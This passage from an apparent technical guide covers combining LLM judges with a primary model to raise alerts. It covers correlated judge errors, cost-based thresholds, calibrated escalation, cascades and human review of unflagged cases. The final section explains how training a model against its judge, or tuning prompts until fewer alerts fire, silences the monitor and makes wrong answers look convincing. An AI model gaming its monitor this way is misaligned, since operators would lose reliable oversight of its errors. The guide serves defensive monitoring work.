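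All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

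The same formula gives 2/(1 + 0.391) = 1.44 votes for a primary model and one judge with the same correlation, so the judge adds less than half a vote. Adding more such judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Other researchers have since found similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product information and found they were worth about 2.6 votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, a larger difference than Kohli's 0.44 and 0.39. *RoPoLL* (2026) calculated that panels like its 13 judges could be worth at most 1.4 to 2.0 votes. That estimate seems to use the correlation between the judges' scores, not their errors, so it would also treat judges as redundant when they agree because they are all correct.

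Kohli's estimate has limits too. Many of the sentence pairs were deliberately ambiguous, so the majority view isn't always the only reasonable one. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also used models that are no longer the latest and didn't test open-ended writing or code review.

People made more varied mistakes than the models on the same kind of task. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

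## Setting the alert thresholds and checking them in use

Even if an operator knows the probability that an alert would be correct, someone still has to decide what probability is high enough to raise it. That depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed case.

### When an alert is worth its cost

Let r be the probability, given both models' scores, that the event to be reported is real. In the detection setting the event is a leak, and in the answer setting it is a wrong answer. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − r)F, because the alert is false with probability 1 − r. Staying silent has an expected cost of rM. The alert is cheaper when (1 − r)F is less than rM, which means

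r > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the formula to alerts about network attacks. They assume that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. In their simulation, this threshold reduced the weighted total of misses and false alarms by orders of magnitude compared with fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. That isn't surprising, because they calculated the total with the same ten-to-one weighting that produced the threshold. They also add a safety rule that passes on any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 even if it is below the threshold, but the rule can never apply with a threshold of 0.09 because every alert in that range is already above it.

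The earlier example had 10,000 coding sessions a day, 100 of them with a leak, and two models with independent errors. Suppose a false alarm wastes $20 of a reviewer's time. If a missed leak costs $380, the threshold is 20/(20 + 380), or 5%. If a missed leak costs $1,980, the threshold is 1%.

| Sessions | Number per day | Share with a leak | Alert at $380 per miss? | Alert at $1,980 per miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
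| Both models flag | 106 | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Only one model flags | 958 | 1.9% | No | Yes |
| Neither model flags | 8,936 | 0.01% | No | No |

At an error correlation of 0.3, only 34% of the sessions that both models flag would contain a leak, but that is still far above either threshold.

The r in this formula has to be a calibrated probability based on both scores. M is the harm an alert would actually prevent, so if reviewers act on only half of the correct alerts, M falls from $380 to $190 and the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%.

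### How many alerts reviewers can handle

The cost formula also assumes that somebody reads every alert. At $1,980 per miss, the system would raise 1,064 alerts a day. If the team can read only 200, it should read the 106 sessions that both models flagged and 94 of the other 958. It would then find about 83 leaks instead of 99.

When review capacity is limited, the threshold rises to (F + s)/(F + M), where s is the value of one more review. In this example s is about $18, and the operator can use this figure to decide whether to hire another reviewer. An operator who doesn't want to calculate s can raise the threshold until the reviewers can handle all the alerts.

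It is better to keep the cost threshold as a minimum and tell someone when the queue overflows than to send reviewers the 200 most suspicious sessions every day, whatever their scores. With a fixed quota, a day without leaks would produce 200 false alarms, and on the day of a large attack, real leaks could be left out of the 200.

Reviewers may also respond differently when alerts become frequent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes this with simple models, and its main example is court judges who see risk scores. In one model, people follow fewer recommendations as the share of cases marked high-risk rises, because their capacity is limited. In another, they follow fewer as they see the tool make more mistakes. The paper cites a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues of sepsis alerts in hospitals, where even a few bad predictions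 could cause alert fatigue. Raji and Liu's models are assumptions about behaviour, and they don't give a number an operator could use.

Such an effect could reverse the choice between two alert rules. Suppose reviewers act on 95% of alerts when none are false, and this rate falls by 5 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage of alerts that are false. If the system alerts only when both models flag a session, it finds 81 leaks and reviewers act on about 67 of them. If it alerts when either model flags a session, it finds 99 leaks, but reviewers act on about 49.

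The slope in that example is invented. An operator can measure the real slope by recording what reviewers do with each alert and occasionally planting a harmless test credential to see whether they catch it.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The cost formula only works if the probabilities are accurate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, set the threshold directly from labelled cases instead. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the aim is for the verdicts that the system accepts to agree with people at a chosen rate. The procedure has five steps:

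1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. The main experiments used 500.
2. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999. Count the verdicts at or above it and how many disagree with the human labels, then compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, try the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
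5. Send the cases below the threshold to a stronger judge, whose threshold comes from the same procedure. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

The upper bound in step 3 is the highest disagreement rate reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose 100 verdicts meet a threshold and people disagree with 5 of them. If the true rate were 9.1%, there would be a 10% chance of seeing 5 or fewer disagreements, so the bound is 9.1% and the threshold passes. With 7 disagreements, the bound is about 11.5% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 7%.

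The thresholds are tested in a fixed order because each extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If an operator tested all of them and kept the loosest one that passed, they could accept any of the bad thresholds. If the operator stops at the first failure, they can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the bound keeps that chance below 10%.

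On a set of summaries with a target of 90%, this method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs. Choosing the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement was below 10%, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate and using a threshold of 0.9 met it in 42%.

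The number of verdicts the system can accept depends on the quality of the confidence scores. Jung and colleagues prompted each model with five sets of example preferences, to simulate five people, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4's ECE on one benchmark from 0.217 to 0.095.

The guarantee has three limits. It concerns agreement with most human labellers, who can be wrong. It is an average over the accepted verdicts, so agreement can be much lower for some kinds of case. It also requires future cases to resemble the calibration set. When the researchers calibrated the method on some chatbots' answers and tested it on answers from others, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but switching chatbots is a fairly mild change.

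The method also assumes that higher confidence means a lower risk of disagreeing with people. If a model makes many of its mistakes at very high confidence, the search can stop near the top of the list, even though a lower threshold would have met the target on average.

Two papers from 2026 try to fix this. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the assumption fails when a judge chooses among many answers, because each answer gets a smaller share of the probability. The paper measured how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless.

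Their solution first makes a shortlist that has, say, a 95% probability of containing the answer people prefer. The system then accepts the judge's choice only if its lead over the rest of the shortlist is large enough for 95% reliability. Together, the two steps guarantee a reliability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is more likely to contain the preferred answer when the judge's lead is larger. This approach could suit an alert that must name one of many possible faults.

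*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) keeps the original search but trains a separate confidence estimator to rank cases where the judge agrees with people above cases where it doesn't. With this estimator, the method met its targets more often on several datasets.

### Two levels and a tolerance

An alert on agreement might have three settings: a minimum score for the primary model, a minimum score for the judge, and a maximum gap between them. To use the fixed-order search, the operator has to arrange the combinations in a single list before looking at the labels. For example:

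| Step | Primary model at least | Judge at least | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each threshold setting on the list triggers all the alerts of the one before it, plus some new ones. The operator recalibrates the scores on one set of labelled cases, then tests the settings in order on a second set and stops when the upper bound on the share of false alerts is too high.

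The tolerance can also suppress the stronger of two alerts. At step 1 of the list, scores of 0.95 and 0.91 raise an alert, but scores of 0.99 and 0.92 don't, because their gap is 0.07. Both models are more confident in the second case. Once both scores have to be high, a maximum gap adds little and can do harm, so it is worth keeping only if labelled cases show that alerts with large gaps are less often correct.

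Trying every combination of settings on the same labelled cases and keeping the best can make the chosen rule look more precise than it is. With ten values for each setting, there are 1,000 combinations. Suppose each one raises 20 alerts on the labelled cases and has a true precision of 70%. A given combination would have a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 of the 20 right. Many combinations would raise nearly the same alerts, but if they amounted to just 50 independent tries, there would be an 84% chance that at least one appeared to have a precision of 90% or more. The operator would choose that one and find out later that its precision is 70%. Measuring the chosen rule on new labelled cases avoids this mistake.

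A similar problem arises with only one setting. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of labelled pairs and used each sample to choose a threshold for passing cases from JEV to GPT-6, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. When they chose the threshold using the observed loss, it broke that limit in 40% to 50% of draws, and more labels didn't help. Using a pessimistic bound on the loss reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6%.

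### How many labels a rare event needs

About 100 labels can be enough when both verdicts are common, but not for rare events. If 1% of sessions contain a leak, a system that never raises an alert agrees with reviewers 99% of the time, so it would pass a 95% agreement target. An operator therefore needs separate targets for precision and for the share of leaks the system catches.

The table uses the same kind of bound as *Trust or Escalate*, for a target of 90% and a 10% chance of error. For precision, the cases are alerts and the failures are false alarms. For the share of leaks caught, the cases are real leaks and the failures are missed leaks.

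| Failures observed | Cases needed | Random sessions needed to find that many leaks, at a 1% base rate | At a 0.01% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| 1 | 38 | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 2 | 52 | 5,200 | 520,000 |

Precision is easy to check, because a system that raises 106 alerts a day produces enough cases in a few hours. Missed leaks are much harder to check for, because reading 2,200 sessions at five minutes each takes more than 180 hours. A calibration set of 500 random sessions would contain about five leaks, and even if the system caught all five, the operator could conclude only that it catches at least 63% of leaks.

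Planting leaks in real sessions adds positive cases with less effort. It can reveal a broken system quickly, but planted leaks may be easier to find than real ones.

### What cascades gained

Li and colleagues tested their cascade, in which GPT-6 decides the cases that JEV is unsure about, on these pairs. They fixed the thresholds in advance:

| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
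|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets of tasks, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade saved most where JEV was already good, and it kept GPT-6's accuracy where JEV was weak by sending more cases to GPT-6. But a threshold chosen on too few relevant cases can fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the procedure chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. The resulting cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

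Rao and Callison-Burch compared cascades with the best single judge on nine human-rated datasets. When JEV passed its uncertain verdicts to a fast, low-priced language model, the cascade never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen on the test cases themselves. More expensive models produced one gain of 3.7 points, but only because the single judges in that comparison were weak. Against the best single judge from either price level, no cascade gained more than 1.7 points. In the main test, cascades matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine datasets.

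The two papers' results are consistent. JEV with GPT-6 beat GPT-6 alone by 0.9 points over the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs in the table, but GPT-6 wasn't the most accurate judge available. In a later analysis that included a third benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 91.1% of the time alone and 91.2% with JEV judging first. A cascade can beat its stronger judge only on cases that JEV gets right with high confidence and the stronger judge gets wrong, and those are rare.

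The main benefit of a cascade is lower cost. An operator could spend some of the savings on reviewing cases that the system doesn't flag.

### What an operator can check without labels

The alarm that Corrada-Emmanuel proposed in September 2025 uses only the judges' verdicts. Suppose two judges check 100 sessions, and the operator wants each to be right on at least 80% of the sessions with leaks and at least 80% of the clean ones. The first judge flags 60 sessions and the second flags 10.

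If the first model meets the standard, it wrongly flags at most 20% of the clean sessions, so at least 50 sessions must contain leaks. If the second model meets the standard, its 10 flags include at least 80% of the sessions with leaks, so at most 12 sessions can contain leaks. The two models therefore can't both meet the standard. The alarm checks every possible number of sessions with leaks and goes off only if no number would allow both models to meet the standard.

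The alarm has no false positives if the questions have right answers, but it can easily miss a bad judge. For example, if both models flag the same 10 sessions, the alarm does not go off, even if all 10 are clean.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, one grader is GPT-4 and the other is a group of humans. Both fell short of the 50% standard, but the alarm should probably have stayed silent because the published counts for the 25 comparisons don't rule out that both met it. If the first answer was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 14, and 5 were ties, both graders could have been right on at least 60% of each type of comparison.

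### Sending disagreements to people

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses the rate of disagreement between two judge models to decide when human review is needed. Models had to work out the laws of three imaginary or historical versions of physics. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every output separately. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs in a round, a person reviewed every disputed case before Zhang released the results.

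All three versions of physics triggered a review. In the first round that people reviewed for each version, the GPT judge was right on 14 of 17 disputed cases for Aristotle's physics. The Claude judge was right on 10 of 12 for a world in which force determines speed and on 12 of 18 for a world in which everything decays over time. The judge that was right more often varied with the version of physics, so an operator shouldn't settle new disputes by trusting whichever judge did better last time.

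A fixed 25% limit on disagreement doesn't suit rare events. In the coding example, the two models normally disagree on 9.6% of sessions. If the judge broke and stopped flagging anything, they would disagree only on the 585 sessions that the primary model flags, and the rate would fall to 5.9%. Alerts that require both models to flag a session would stop, and the 25% limit would never trigger a review. An operator should compare the disagreement rate with its usual level and investigate a fall as well as a rise. Tracking how often each model flags a session also helps.

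Zhang's protocol sends people only the cases on which the judges disagree, so it can't find a mistake that both judges made.

### Reviewing cases that raised no alert

To find out how often both models miss the same thing, people have to review a random sample of the cases that raised no alert. Choosing only cases with a middling score or a large gap between the models' scores would leave out the most worrying ones, where both models are confident and wrong. Language models repeated 96% of the confident JEV errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined. The reviewers shouldn't see the models' scores, which might influence them.

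A small sample can be enough to find wrong answers. In the earlier example, 18% of the answers that both models accepted were wrong, so a person who checked 100 of them would find about 18 errors.

Missed leaks are harder to estimate. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 8,936 sessions that neither model flagged and finds no leaks. With 95% confidence, the leak rate among these sessions is below 1%, which still allows up to 89 missed leaks a day. To show that there are fewer than 10 a day, reviewers would have to read about 2,700 sessions without finding a leak. They could read 90 a day for a month, as long as nothing important changed during that month.

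An operator can reduce the number of reviews needed by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily. If reviewers read one in 10 of the suspicious sessions and one in 100 of the others, each leak they find counts as 10 leaks in the first group or 100 in the second when they estimate the total. The sessions that both models scored near zero still need a reasonable share of the reviews, because the leaks that both models missed are among them.

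### What to measure again after a change

A threshold that worked last month can stop working even if nobody has touched it.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New version of the primary model | Its calibration, how often the judge shares its errors, the precision of alerts and the rate of missed cases |
| New version of the judge, or a new prompt or score format | The judge's calibration, the usual gap and the thresholds |
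| New kinds of input | All of the above, using newly labelled cases |
| New base rate | The precision and number of alerts |
| Training the primary model on the judge's score | The judge's acceptance of wrong answers, using new outputs and human labels |
| New costs or more reviewers | Nothing, but the operator has to recalculate the threshold |

Model versions can change without notice. Most of the requests that Rao and Callison-Burch sent didn't name a fixed version, and they warn that the same model name may later return different verdicts. Operators should specify an exact version where the provider allows it. They can also keep a few hundred labelled cases and rescore them regularly. When Li and colleagues ran JEV on JudgeBench again, 7 of its 350 verdicts had changed, but the number of correct verdicts had changed by only one. Comparing the scores as well as the accuracy can help, because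 accuracy alone can hide such changes.

Even a small change to the prompt can change a verdict. JEV repeated its verdict on all 96 requests that the researchers resent unchanged, but changed 4 of 48 verdicts when they reworded the instructions.

Old labelled cases can't show that the inputs have changed. If the share of sessions with a leak fell from 1% to 0.1%, the precision of alerts that need both flags would drop from 77% to about 24%, even if both models behaved as before on sessions with and without leaks.

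Training the primary model to get high scores from the judge is the most serious change. Rao and Callison-Burch note that language-model judges already supply rewards for training. In the earlier example, 40% of the primary model's answers were wrong, but among the answers the judge accepted, only 18% were wrong. If training teaches the primary model to give only the kinds of answer the judge accepts, and the mix of those answers stays the same, the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 18%. But the judge now accepts every wrong answer, so the alert on disagreement never fires.

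The primary model might also learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and accuracy could then fall while the scores improve. The main studies of disagreement between models didn't test a primary model trained against its judge, so it isn't clear how quickly the signal would weaken. Repeatedly rewriting the primary model's prompt until the judge raises fewer alerts could have the same effect without any training.

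The safest approach is to use one judge for training and a different one for alerts, and never to choose prompts or model versions by the alert judge's scores. Because the two judges may make the same errors, people still need to review a random sample of the answers that both accept.
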